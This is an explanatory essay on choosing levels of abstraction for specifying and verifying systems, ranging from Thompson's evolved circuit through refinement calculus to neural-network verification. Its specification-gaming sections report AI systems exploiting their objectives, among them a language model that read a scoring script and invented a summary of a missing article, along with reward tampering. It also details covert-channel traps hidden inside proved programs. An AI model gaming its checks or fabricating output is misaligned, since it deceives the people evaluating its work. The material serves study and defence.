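# Choosing the level of abstraction at which an AI system's goals are specified and checked

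## Levels of abstraction and what it means to meet a specification at one

A level of abstraction is a chosen set of features used to describe a system. A chess program can be described at different levels as a rating, a sequence of moves, a long list of numbers in memory, or electric charge moving through silicon. Anyone who wants a system to do something must specify the goal at some level and then check, perhaps at a different level, whether the system meets that specification. Computer science contributes methods for proving that programs meet their specifications, and philosophy contributes a vocabulary for describing the levels. Both are relevant to artificial intelligence because developers build most AI systems by search. They write down an objective, and a training procedure looks for a system that scores well on it. The objective does not guide the search on features it leaves out.

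### Thompson's circuit

In an early and well-documented example, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit in 1996. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Thompson's candidates were configurations of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose small logic cells a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the task as telling two tones apart. Given a square wave at 1 kHz or 10 kHz, the circuit's output should go to +5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

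So the goal was digital, a single output bit that depended on the input. The task would have been trivial with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. The circuit had only a ten-by-ten block of cells in a corner of the chip and no outside components. Each cell passes a signal along in a few nanoseconds, but the circuit had to distinguish periods of a tenth of a millisecond and a millisecond, about five orders of magnitude longer, and many people thought it could not work.

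Thompson tested every candidate circuit on the real chip, not in simulation. Each circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was the difference between the average output for one tone and the average for the other. His earlier experiments had recorded only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, which is the level of abstraction at which the goal itself was stated. They failed because evolution depends on rewarding very small improvements. When the voltage score weighted the two tones equally, a useless circuit that wired its input straight to its output scored slightly above zero because of quirks of the measurement, and the population could not evolve past such circuits. Thompson adjusted the weights until they scored zero.

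The run used fifty candidates of 1,800 bits each and took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first random generation output a constant +5 volts. By generation 220, the best one more or less copied its input. Over the next couple of thousand generations, the oscilloscope showed waveforms that "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about generation 4,100, the last stray spikes had gone and the output switched cleanly between the two voltages.

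To find the cells that mattered, Thompson froze cells at constant values, keeping each freeze that did no harm, until only 32 working cells remained. Some of those 32 had no connected path to the output, so on the circuit diagram they could not affect it, yet freezing one of them severely degraded the behaviour. He suspected that they affected the rest of the circuit through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. A logic gate is physically a small group of transistors with high amplification, and it behaves like a 0-or-1 device only if the designer avoids certain arrangements, such as feedback loops that run without a clock. The evolutionary process was free to use those arrangements. Later laboratory work explained much of the circuit but not the core of its timing. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced the behaviour.

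The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for one of the tones began to pulse briefly to the wrong voltage. When he moved the configuration to another region of the same chip, the fittest circuit lost about 7% of its score, and a hundred more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. In the 1997 paper he only raised the question of how the circuit would perform on a second chip. It performed worse in later tests on a nominally identical one.

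Chips of the same model differ enough to matter. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four FPGAs of one modern type and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz. They also explain that so few people followed up Thompson's work because the manufacturer discontinued his chip and later models had undocumented configuration formats. After engineers decoded a newer chip's format, the replication in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) produced a working tone discriminator on that chip.

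Thompson removed the usual constraints on purpose, to find out what evolution would do with the physics. Designers accept those constraints, he argued, because otherwise they would have to solve coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon at each stage. They break the system into parts and restrict how the parts interact so that they can ignore the physics. The digital description of a chip holds only as long as somebody enforces those restrictions.

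### Observables, levels and behaviours

These are two descriptions of the same chip, and for Thompson's circuit they conflict. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders developed a precise method for keeping such descriptions separate. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) applies it to several problems, including the Turing test, and *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* (Floridi, 2008) defends it as a general method of analysis.

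A typed variable is a name together with the set of values it may take. An observable is a typed variable plus a statement of which feature of the system it represents. In Floridi's example, Peter and Ann both record height with a variable *h* that ranges over the rational numbers. Peter means feet and Ann means metres, so they share a typed variable but have different observables.

A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables, and anything outside the set is invisible at that level. A wine merchant's level contains maker, vintage and price, while a taster's contains acidity, colour and tannin. Each is better for some purposes, and neither is the correct level for wine. Floridi holds that levels belong to descriptions, and he concedes to critics that the rival view, that reality itself has layers, is probably untenable. Someone therefore has to choose the level, and can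 choose wrongly, and the choice determines in advance which questions about the system can be answered.

Not every combination of values occurs. Four traffic lights at a crossing, each red, amber or green, have 81 conceivable combinations, but they should never all be green at once. Floridi defines the behaviour of a system at a level as a predicate, a true-or-false condition on the observables, that holds for only the combinations the system can show. In digital electronics, the observables are wires with the value 0 or 1, and the behaviour is the condition that each gate's output is the right Boolean function of its inputs. A specification is also a predicate on observables, but it holds for the acceptable combinations, whether or not they occur.

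Floridi connects levels with a gradient of abstractions, which is a finite set of levels, each with its behaviour, together with relations between the observables of different levels. The relations must keep the behaviours consistent, so that anything the finer level permits corresponds to something the coarser level permits. In a nested gradient, the relation is a function that maps each observation at the finer level to exactly one at the coarser level, and every coarser observation has at least one finer counterpart. For example, the coarse level for a traffic light has one observable, colour, with the values red, amber and green. The finer level has the wavelength *w*, and the function maps *w* to red whenever λ_red ≤ *w* ≤ λ′_red, with similar bands for amber and green.

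The finer level's behaviour confines *w* to those three bands. A faulty lamp that glows between red and amber breaks the condition and has no colour at the coarse level. Thompson's chip had a similar problem, because the digital description cannot represent an influence between two cells that no wire connects. Computer scientists call a more detailed description a refinement if it keeps every guarantee of the one it replaces, and the chip's physics was not a refinement of its logic diagram.

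### When a specification can match a goal

Let C be the set of detailed systems or behaviours, A the set of coarse descriptions, and α: C → A the abstraction map, the function in a nested gradient that sends each detailed item to its coarse description. A specification at the coarse level is a set Φ ⊆ A of acceptable descriptions. It accepts every item whose description lies in Φ:

α⁻¹(Φ) = {c ∈ C : α(c) ∈ Φ}.

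The intended goal is a set I ⊆ C of the items that the people setting the specification would in fact accept. I corresponds to the "ideal specification" in Rudner and Toner's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021), and Φ corresponds to their "design specification". They add a "revealed specification" for what the system actually does in use.

Some Φ matches the goal exactly, so that α⁻¹(Φ) = I, if and only if any two items c and c′ with the same coarse description, α(c) = α(c′), are either both in I or both outside it.

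To prove one direction, suppose α⁻¹(Φ) = I and α(c) = α(c′). An item is in I exactly when its description is in Φ, and c and c′ have the same description, so I contains both items or neither. For the other direction, suppose I contains both or neither of any two items with the same description, and let Φ = α(I), the set of descriptions of acceptable items. Every item in I has its description in Φ. Conversely, if the description of c is in Φ, then some c′ in I has the same description, so c is in I as well.

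Four circuits illustrate the condition. Two resemble stages of Thompson's run, one resembles his final result, and one is the circuit a manufacturer would have wanted.

| Circuit | On the test bench | On a second chip |
|---|---|---|
| c₁: tells the tones apart on any chip | pass | pass |
| c₂: tells them apart only on the chip where it evolved | pass | fail |
| c₃: puts out a constant +5 volts | fail | fail |
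| c₄: copies its input to its output | fail | fail |

Let α record only the bench result, so that A = {pass, fail}. There are four possible specifications. The empty set accepts nothing, {pass} accepts c₁ and c₂, {fail} accepts c₃ and c₄, and {pass, fail} accepts everything. If the goal is to show that an unclocked circuit can do the job at all, then I = {c₁, c₂} and {pass} matches it exactly. If the goal is a part to sell, then I = {c₁}, and none of the four specifications matches it, because c₁ and c₂ have the same description. There are sixteen possible goals for four items, and this level can express four of them.

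Adding the second chip as an observable gives three descriptions: pass-pass, pass-fail and fail-fail. Eight goals are now expressible, including {c₁}. Any goal expressible at a coarser level is also expressible at a finer one. Two items that agree on all the finer observables also agree on the coarser ones, so a goal that never separates items with the same coarse description never separates items with the same finer description. But a finer level takes more work. In the limit, where every item has its own description, any goal is expressible, but someone has to sort the items one at a time.

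Combining two coarse levels can also help. Floridi imagines one spectator who sees a chessboard only along its files, the columns that run from one player to the other, and another who sees only the ranks. To the first, a rook that moves along its file appears to stand still, and captures look almost random. Together, the two views give back nearly the whole game. Floridi says they give back all of it, but if the spectators cannot tell White's two rooks apart, rooks on a1 and h8 give the same pair of views as rooks on a8 and h1. No rule stated in terms of the two views could then allow one position and forbid the other.

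When no Φ matches, one can still choose which kind of error to accept. A strict specification contains only descriptions whose items are all acceptable, so it excludes every bad item but also some good ones. The sound approximations used to check neural networks are strict in this way. A lenient specification, α(I), includes every good item but also some bad ones. In the example of the part to sell, where only bench results are available, the strict specification is empty and the lenient one is {pass}, so the engineer can either ship nothing or ship circuits that may fail on the customer's chip.

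A bad item that a specification accepts does little damage until someone comes across it, and search makes that more likely. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gave the now standard definition of the term, which is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In the notation above, the search ends on an item c with α(c) ∈ Φ and c ∉ I. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong learning algorithm can find an intricate solution of this kind where a weaker one would have found something nearer the intended solution, so the same slightly wrong Φ gets more dangerous as algorithms improve. The usual example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which the developers used the game's score as the objective. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained agent circled in a lagoon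 and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Language models also game their specifications. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation function but developers or users did not intend it. They built eight settings where gaming was possible, and every frontier model they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of them. In one setting, a model has to summarise several articles, one of which is an empty file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article. In four pairs of open models, compared before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward) to reason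 at length, the training raised the rate of gaming by between 32% and 170%.

By that definition, Thompson's circuit was not gaming for Thompson, who had hoped for something of the sort, but it would have been for a manufacturer with the same bench and the same score. The circuit, the map α and the set Φ are the same in both cases, and only I differs.

### Three ways to fail

A system can pass its check and still miss the goal for three reasons, and the matching condition separates them.

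The specification can be wrong even when the level can express the goal. In this case, no two items with the same description are separated by I, so a correct Φ exists, but someone wrote a different one. In a block-stacking task that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a simulated robot arm was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The positions of the blocks' faces were enough to state the goal: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. Thompson's equal weights were also a mistake of this type, which is why two new constants corrected it.

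A level of abstraction can be too coarse for any specification at that level to work. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched video of a robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. Instead of taking hold of the object, the hand learned to hover in front of it, where it seemed from the camera's angle to have a grip. If hovering and grasping produce the same picture, no rule for judging pictures can tell them apart. The experimenters added visual cues that helped people estimate depth, which amounts to adding a new observable. Thompson proposed a similar remedy for his circuits, which was to score each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures. According to Whitley and colleagues, he later built a controlled test environment along these lines, called the Evolvatron.

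The running system may also not match its description in the way the check assumes. A check examines a record of c, such as a diagram, a log or a number in memory, and this record ought to equal α(c). If it does not, the checker learns nothing about c by finding the record in Φ. An engineer who certified Thompson's circuit from its logic diagram would have made this mistake, even if the reasoning from the diagram was valid. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because of a bug in the simulator. They attribute the underlying problem to "a failure of abstraction" rather than to the bug, since the designer had assumed physics that the simulator did not have. Reward tampering is another example. An agent changes the stored score or the mechanism that computes it, so the score may be high even though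 the behaviour it ought to describe has not changed.

Other classifications group these failures differently. Krakovna and colleagues list three challenges: capturing the human concept of the task, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the domain, and preventing tampering. The first covers both a wrong Φ and a level that is too coarse, while the other two mostly concern the link between the system and its description. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from badly constrained environments, though they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. Separating a wrong Φ from a coarse level is useful because they need different repairs. Rewriting the specification fixes a wrong Φ but doesn't help when the level is too coarse, which requires a new observable.

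The line between a level that is too coarse and a specification that is wrong can also be unclear. The level was too coarse if the block-stacking reward had access only to the height of one face, but the specification was wrong if the reward could have used the positions of all the faces. It is best to settle this by convention and count everything the checker records as part of the level, whether or not Φ mentions it. With that convention, the nine cases that follow can be sorted by these three failures, though some belong under more than one.

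## A proved program that can still leak a password

Refinement calculus is a set of rules for turning a specification into a program in small steps, each proved correct. Ralph-Johan Back introduced it in his 1978 doctoral thesis, building on Edsger Dijkstra's work on program proofs. This section describes a login program that has a correct, computer-checked proof that it satisfies its specification, but still gives the administrator's password to anyone who knows how to ask for it. The program leaks the password through a choice that the specification leaves open. Similar programs leak through features that the specification doesn't mention.

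### Programs as predicate transformers

The weakest precondition of a program S for a condition Q, written wp(S, Q), is the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees S will finish with Q true. If S subtracts 5 from x and Q is x > 10, then wp(S, Q) is x > 15. Each program thus defines a function from conditions on the final state to conditions on the starting state, called a predicate transformer. Four rules are enough for the examples below.

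- wp(x := E, Q) is Q with E written in place of x.
- wp(S; T, Q) = wp(S, wp(T, Q)), where S; T means "run S, then T".
- wp(S ⊓ T, Q) = wp(S, Q) ∧ wp(T, Q), where S ⊓ T means "run S or T", and the user has no say in which.
- If an operation S comes with a precondition P, which the caller must make sure of beforehand, its weakest precondition for Q is P ∧ wp(S, Q).

A specification is also a program in this sense, though often no computer could run it. For example, "Set x to the whole number for which x² ≤ n < (x + 1)²" specifies the square root of n, rounded down, without giving a way to find it.

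Program T refines S, written S ⊑ T, if T guarantees everything S guarantees, that is, if wp(S, Q) implies wp(T, Q) for every Q. Suppose S sets x to either 0 or 1, and T always sets it to 0. S guarantees x ≤ 1 but not x = 0, since wp(S, x = 0) is (0 = 0) ∧ (1 = 0), which is false. T guarantees both, so T refines S, but S does not refine T. Refinement may remove free choices, and may make a program work from starting states where the original guaranteed nothing.

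McIver, Meinicke and Morgan (2010), in *Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference*, give an equivalent definition that doesn't use Q. From any starting state where S is sure to finish, T may reach only final states that S could also reach. They point out that a free choice in S can mean either that the customer doesn't care which option the program takes, or that something unpredictable decides while the program runs. The calculus treats both alike, and the login example depends on this.

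Large projects depend on two further properties of refinement. If M refines S and I refines M, I also refines S, so a long development can be split into many small steps. And if I refines S, replacing S with I inside any larger program refines that program, so separate teams can work on separate parts.

### Changing how the data is stored

The definition compares two programs through conditions on the same variables, but programmers usually also replace the variables with different ones. Data refinement covers this case. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) illustrates it with a machine that stores natural numbers and returns the largest. The paper uses the B method, in which a developer writes both the specification and the program, and a tool lists the statements to prove at each step.

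The specification keeps a set S, which starts empty. The operation *store*(n) adds n to S, and *get* returns the maximum of S, with the precondition that S is not empty. The program keeps only one number, s, which starts at 0. Its *store*(n) sets s to n if s < n, and its *get* returns s.

A third condition, s = max(S ∪ {0}), links the two. B programmers call it the glue. It holds at the start, when S is empty and s is 0. If it holds before *store*(n), it holds afterwards, because the new s is the larger of the old s and n, which is the maximum of the enlarged set together with 0. When S is not empty, *get* returns the same number in both versions, because no natural number is below 0. After someone stores 3, 8 and 5, the specification's state is {3, 5, 8} and the program's is only 8, but users can't tell the difference because *get* returns 8 in both.

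At this level of abstraction, the observables are the calls, their arguments and the values they return. Jaeger and Hardin call this view extensional. It treats any two correct sorting programs as equal, regardless of how they work or how long they take.

### Four openings for a malicious developer

Éric Jaeger worked for the French government's information-security directorate. International security standards require formal methods at their highest levels of assurance, so an evaluator there might well receive a program together with a proof. Jaeger and Hardin imagine a developer who plants a trap in the program but still delivers a machine-checked proof of compliance. The developer deliberately exploits whatever the specification leaves unconstrained, as evolution did without intent on Thompson's chip. Jaeger and Hardin deliberately kept their examples simple, and they warn that real traps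 are hard to find by reading code.

**States that occur only during an operation.** An airlock has two doors, and its specification has an invariant (a condition every operation must preserve) that the doors are not both open. One operation opens door 1 if door 2 is locked. The developer's version of this operation opens door 1 and then, if a secret trigger is present, opens door 2, waits, and locks it again.

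B requires the invariant to hold between operations, but not during one. The weakest precondition doesn't capture these intermediate states either. Suppose door 2 is locked at the start. For any postcondition Q, working back through the three assignments gives Q with door 1 open and door 2 locked, because the last assignment to door 2 overwrites the earlier one. The honest operation gives the same condition, so the calculus treats the two programs as equal, even though the one with three assignments has both doors open at the same time partway through. Jaeger and Hardin worry that customers will read "invariant" as "always true".

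Suppose a file system's *read* operation returns a file's contents to users with the right to read it. Its precondition is that the file exists. If the file doesn't exist, the fourth rule makes the weakest precondition false for every Q. False implies everything, so in that case any behaviour is a correct refinement.

When someone asks for a missing file, the developer's version of *read* creates a new file containing a secret and gives one chosen user the right to read it. It also leaves the new file out of the system's count of files, which makes it practically invisible. B would reject calls to *read* without a proof that the file exists, but only if the caller is also written in B. The proof assistant Coq has the same gap. A programmer can specify a function that returns the first element of a list and require, as an extra argument, a proof that the list isn't empty. Coq removes these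 proofs when it produces the final program, which may then return a secret whenever it is given an empty list.

The distinction between types can be lost in the same way. Jaeger and Hardin recount an attack on PKCS#11, a standard interface for devices that hold cryptographic keys. Such a device encrypts and decrypts messages for its owner and never reveals an unencrypted key, but it can export one key encrypted with a second. In a model where encrypted messages and encrypted keys are different types, one can prove that no sequence of calls reveals a key. In the device both are strings of bits, so an attacker can export a key, submit the result as an encrypted message, have the device decrypt it with the second key, and read the first. The running system did not match its description, which is the last of the three ways to fail in the previous section.

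A login manager stores accounts and passwords. Its *accounts* operation gives a logged-in user the list of accounts. The specification requires the list to contain every account exactly once but leaves the order open, because nobody cared about it.

The developer's version sorts the list in ascending order if the administrator's password comes before a value called *guess* in some fixed ordering of passwords, and in descending order otherwise. The developer can change *guess* between calls, halving the range of possible passwords each time. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters, so 38 calls are enough to find the administrator's, provided that the system has at least two accounts. The program is easy to prove correct because the specification guarantees only what holds for every possible order, and the program always returns one of those orders.

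The smallest example specifies a single operation, *go*, that returns either true or false. One correct refinement always returns true. Another copies a private key into a hidden variable when it starts. Each call returns true if the variable is even and false if it is odd, then halves it, rounding down, so 256 calls reveal a 256-bit key.

Data refinement makes such traps easier to build. Jaeger and Hardin specify truth values abstractly in Coq and then represent them as natural numbers, with even numbers for false and odd for true. The specification doesn't distinguish one even number from another, so a program can hide information in which one it uses.

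Jaeger and Hardin then tighten the specification of *accounts* so that the result is a fixed function of the set of accounts, which means its order can no longer depend on the password. The developer answers with a version that returns the correct list but leaks the password through quantities outside the model. It waits 10 units of time before returning the list if the password comes before *guess* and 20 if it doesn't. It also writes the encoded password into the output variable at the start and overwrites it before the operation ends, in case someone can look in between.

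### Why safety survives refinement and confidentiality may not

The wp definition compares starting states with final states, while *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) compares whole runs, which are sequences of states. A system is the set of runs it can produce. One system refines another if, once someone has translated its detailed states into coarse ones, its runs are a subset of the other's.

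This kind of refinement catches bugs. Wayne's tutorial *Specification Refinement* starts with a specification in which two threads each add 1 to a counter in a single step. In a more detailed version, each thread reads the counter and later writes back the value it read plus 1. The model checker, a program that searches through the possible runs, finds one in which both threads read 0 and write 1, so the counter ends at 1, which the original specification never permits. A version with a lock passes the check. It also counts as a refinement of the faulty version, because all of its runs are also runs of the faulty version.

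A safety requirement such as "the system never writes to the network after reading a file" defines a set P of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs lie in P. If the specification's set of runs, S, is contained in P, and the program's set, T, is contained in S, then T is contained in P. Refinement therefore preserves every requirement of this form, which Clarkson and Schneider call a trace property. This includes the airlock requirement, because runs in B contain only the states between operations, and the doors are never both open in those states.

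Confidentiality has a different form. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that is free to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. Their policy requires that the possible outputs not depend on h. The system satisfies this policy, but some of its refinements don't.

| System | Possible outputs if h = 0 | Possible outputs if h = 1 | Satisfies the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| outputs 0, 1 or h | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | yes |
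| always outputs 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| outputs 0 or h | 0 | 0, 1 | no |
| always outputs h | 0 | 1 | no |

If each run is written as a pair of the secret h and the output, the original system has all four possible runs: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The system that always outputs h has only (0, 0) and (1, 1). These two runs were harmless in the original because the other two were also possible, so an observer who saw a 0 could not tell whether h was 0 or 1. With the other two removed, the output reveals h. Counting the original itself, nine refinements always produce an output, and six of them violate the policy.

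No set P of acceptable runs can express this policy. To accept the original system, P would have to contain all four runs, and it would then accept the leaking system too. So checking one run at a time is too coarse a level of abstraction for this goal, whatever the specification. The policy is a hyperproperty, which Clarkson and Schneider define as a set of acceptable systems, each a set of runs. A limit on the average response time over all runs is another, since one slow run may be fine if enough fast ones balance it.

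Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. Jaeger and Hardin think the name may overstate the matter. Refinement constrains what a program returns, whereas confidentiality constrains how the program arrives at it. Refinement is also supposed to preserve the properties that a specification describes, but the independence of outputs from secrets is a property of the specification itself. McIver and Morgan (2003) deny that it is a paradox. They say that refinement is relative to a chosen set of properties, and that traditional refinement doesn't preserve speed either.

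They are right about the logic. But the free choice in *accounts* can easily mislead people, because it has the two readings that McIver and colleagues distinguish. A customer who leaves the order open because it doesn't matter may also be relying on the order to carry no information. The calculus checks the program only against the assumption that the order doesn't matter.

### Removing the freedom

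One reply is to keep the same level of abstraction but remove the developer's choices. Jaeger and Hardin recommend total specifications, which cover every input. In the file system, the test for whether the file exists would move from the precondition into the operation, which would change nothing if the file were missing. This closes the second opening by changing only the specification.

A complete specification fixes the result of every operation. If *accounts* had to list the names in ascending order, their order could not carry a message. Jaeger and Hardin consider complete specifications impractical. B has no way to state that a specification is complete, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it is. A specification can also stop being complete when a developer changes the data representation, for instance by storing a set as an ordered list. Even when every result is fixed,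 the running time can vary and could carry a message.

Clarkson and Schneider discuss a weaker requirement, observational determinism. If two runs look the same to a public user at the start, they must keep looking the same to that user, whatever the secrets are. It takes a pair of runs to violate this requirement, and refinement, which removes runs from a system, never creates a new pair. The requirement therefore survives refinement, as does any hyperproperty that passes from a system to all its subsets. They prove that satisfaction and refinement agree for exactly these hyperproperties.

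One can check such a rule by running two copies of a program side by side, with the same public inputs and different secrets, and proving that their public outputs agree. This is an ordinary safety property of the doubled program, so the old methods apply, but the level of abstraction must now cover what is observable in both runs together. The rule also excludes harmless variation. The system that outputs 0, 1 or h fails it from the start, and so does a system whose visible behaviour depends on a harmless scheduler, the part of an operating system that decides which thread runs next.

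### Recording what an observer could know

*The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) leaves the free choices in place and adds a new observable, the shadow. An attacker knows the program text and sees a visible variable v but not a hidden variable h. The shadow, H, is the set of values that h could have as far as the attacker can tell. If a program picks h from {0, 1, 2, 3} and then sets v to 0 if h is even and 1 if it is odd, H becomes {0, 2} or {1, 3}. For each outcome of the refined program, the specification must have an outcome with the same v and h whose shadow is no larger, so the attacker can learn no more than the specification allows.

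The definition of ⊑ stays the same, except that Q now ranges over more conditions, including "h might be 7". As a result, "set v to h" no longer refines "choose any v", although it did in the original calculus. The attacker learns nothing about h from "choose any v", so that program's weakest precondition for "h might be 7" is "h might be 7". After "set v to h", the attacker knows h exactly, so 7 remains possible only if h is 7, and the weakest precondition is "h = 7". Refinement fails because "h might be 7" doesn't imply "h = 7".

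Morgan also shows that keeping the usual laws of refinement forces a pessimistic view of the attacker. One might hope that a program which copies h into v and at once overwrites v with 0 is safe if the attacker sees only the final v. Add a harmless step that chooses v freely from its set of possible values V, written v :∈ V, and apply the ordinary laws:

(v := h; v := 0); v :∈ V
= v := h; (v := 0; v :∈ V)
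= v := h; v :∈ V
⊑ v := h

The second line regroups the steps. The third drops an assignment that the next step would overwrite, and the last resolves the free choice by leaving v unchanged. The resulting program displays h. If refinement never introduces leaks, the original program must already have leaked h, so the model has to assume that the attacker remembers every earlier value of v. By a similar argument, it must also assume that the attacker sees which branch runs.

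With these powers in the model, the shadow rules out several of the tricks above. The sorted list and the briefly visible encoded password both fail because they shrink the set of possible passwords. Even the version of *accounts* that waits 10 or 20 units fails, because the attacker sees which branch it takes. The model still omits time, so a single step whose duration depends on a secret would pass. The airlock also passes if both doors and the trigger are visible variables, because Morgan deliberately keeps every classical refinement that involves only visible variables.

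*Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2024) applies the idea to a public flight-tracking site. Planes make detours around secret critical locations, so anyone who watches their positions can work out where those locations are. In the secured model, the public position shows the plane on its planned route and a hidden variable records its real position, so the shadow doesn't shrink. But the result only covers observers who rely solely on the published position, not someone who can also watch the plane from the ground with binoculars.

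A set of possible values also ignores how likely each value is. If the system that outputs 0, 1 or h picks each option with probability one third, its output equals h two times in three. The shadow is still {0, 1} after every output, but an attacker who began with even odds now has two-to-one odds that h is the value they saw. McIver and colleagues replace the shadow with a probability distribution over the hidden values. They allow a program to leak as much as its specification does, but no more, so a program that reveals two bits of a number is acceptable if the specification reveals three. Unlike Morgan's model, theirs leaves out free choices.

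### Schedulers and intermediate steps

When several threads run at once, the scheduler can turn an open choice into a leak even if no programmer intended harm. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) shows this with a stack, where *pop* removes the most recently added item. Two threads push 0 and 1 onto the stack, and each later pops an item into a public variable. A third thread waits for both pushes, pushes 2, and then reads a secret bit.

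In the specification, each *pop* happens in a single instant. If both happen before the third thread reads the secret, the scheduler has to fix their results without using the secret. If either happens after the 2 is pushed, the public variables can contain only 1 and 2, so neither matches a secret of 0. In one published implementation, *pop* first reads how far the stack extends and then searches downwards for an item. A scheduler can pause both *pop* operations between these steps, let the third thread read the secret, and then choose which one finishes first. The first to finish gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the scheduler can make the first thread's public variable equal the secret every time. The implementation is still a correct refinement of the stack.

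Attiya and Enea therefore include schedulers in the level of abstraction. Strong observational refinement requires that, for every scheduler of a program using the implementation, some scheduler of the same program using the specification produces the same set of observations. Ordinary refinement requires only that the implementation's observations be a subset of the specification's. Because the two sets are equal under the stronger condition, every hyperproperty of the program's observable actions carries over from the specification to the implementation. Some data structures can't meet this standard against a specification with instantaneous operations. For those, Attiya and Enea suggest a less idealised specification that shows some of the freedom a scheduler has during an operation, so that anyone reasoning from the specification has to allow for it.

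They also proved that strong observational refinement is equivalent to the existence of a forward simulation, in which the specification can match each step of the implementation. Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) found that one direction of this result fails when runs can be infinite. In their counterexample, two threads each try to add to a shared number, and a hostile scheduler alternates between them so that each attempt makes the other fail, and neither thread finishes. With the specification, both threads must finish, yet a forward simulation still exists because the specification can match each of the endless internal steps by doing nothing. Derrick and colleagues repair the result by adding a progress condition that forbids an infinite series of such steps.

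The most recent of these methods also covers systems that allow some information to flow. In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) consider a kernel, the core of an operating system, that passes messages between threads. A policy lists which threads may send information to which others. It lets thread 1 send to thread 2, for example, but not the reverse.

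The insecure version of the *send* operation leaks information in two ways. First, it adds 1 to the receiver's message counter before checking the policy, then subtracts 1 if the policy forbids the message. Another thread can read the counter before the subtraction. Second, the operation reveals to the sender when the receiver's queue is full, so thread 2 can signal to thread 1 by letting its own queue fill up or emptying it. A standard refinement proof that compares only the contents of the queues succeeds for both this version and the secure one.

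Sun and colleagues add a relation and a map. The relation specifies which states each thread cannot tell apart, and the link between program and specification must respect it, which exposes the "queue full" message. The map matches steps of the program to steps of the specification. A program step with no counterpart must change nothing that another thread can see, which exposes the counter. Any other program step must correspond to a specific step of the specification by the same thread, so that the policy allows both or forbids both.

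They applied the method to the message-passing part of ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems. An earlier study had reported two such channels in the single-processor version. Sun and colleagues found both again in the multicore version, and used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove a corrected design secure. Proving the extra conditions took little more work than an ordinary refinement proof. Their model assumes that the choice of which thread runs next never depends on a secret. It also assumes that threads can't observe time, so the version of *accounts* that waits 10 or 20 units and then returns the correct list would pass.

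## Neural networks verified in exact arithmetic and run in rounded arithmetic

The proofs in the previous section start from a specification and work down to a program. Training a neural network produces a great many numbers that nobody derived from a specification, so anyone who wants a guarantee has to start from those numbers and work up to a description simple enough to check. Patrick and Radhia Cousot supplied the theory for this in *Abstract interpretation* (1977), which unified several methods of program analysis that had seemed unrelated. Researchers have since used it to prove that networks give the same answer when the input changes slightly. Most of these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but networks run in rounded arithmetic, where the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. An attacker can exploit this difference to hide a network's misbehaviour.

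### Two domains and two maps

Abstract interpretation uses two domains. The concrete domain contains sets of states that the program could be in, such as sets of real numbers for one variable. The abstract domain contains descriptions of those sets that a computer can store, such as intervals. The map α sends a set to its tightest description, and γ sends a description to the set of all states it covers. If a variable could be 1, 2 or 5, α gives the interval [1, 5], and γ([1, 5]) is the set of all real numbers from 1 to 5. This α describes a whole set, unlike the α of the first section, which described a single item.

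The two maps form a Galois connection if, for every set S and every description a,

α(S) ≤ a exactly when S ⊆ γ(a),

where ≤ means "at least as precise as". Putting α(S) itself in place of a gives S ⊆ γ(α(S)). Going to the abstract domain and back may therefore add states, such as 3 or 4.7 in the example, but never loses one.

*AbsSynthe* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that uses such a pair to design controllers that keep a circuit out of unsafe states. The tool groups the circuit's states into blocks to reduce computation. Its α gives the smallest collection of blocks that covers a set of states, and a second map gives the largest collection that lies wholly inside the set. These maps correspond to the lenient and strict specifications of the first section. The tool treats a block as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state, so a controller that works for the blocks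 also works for the circuit.

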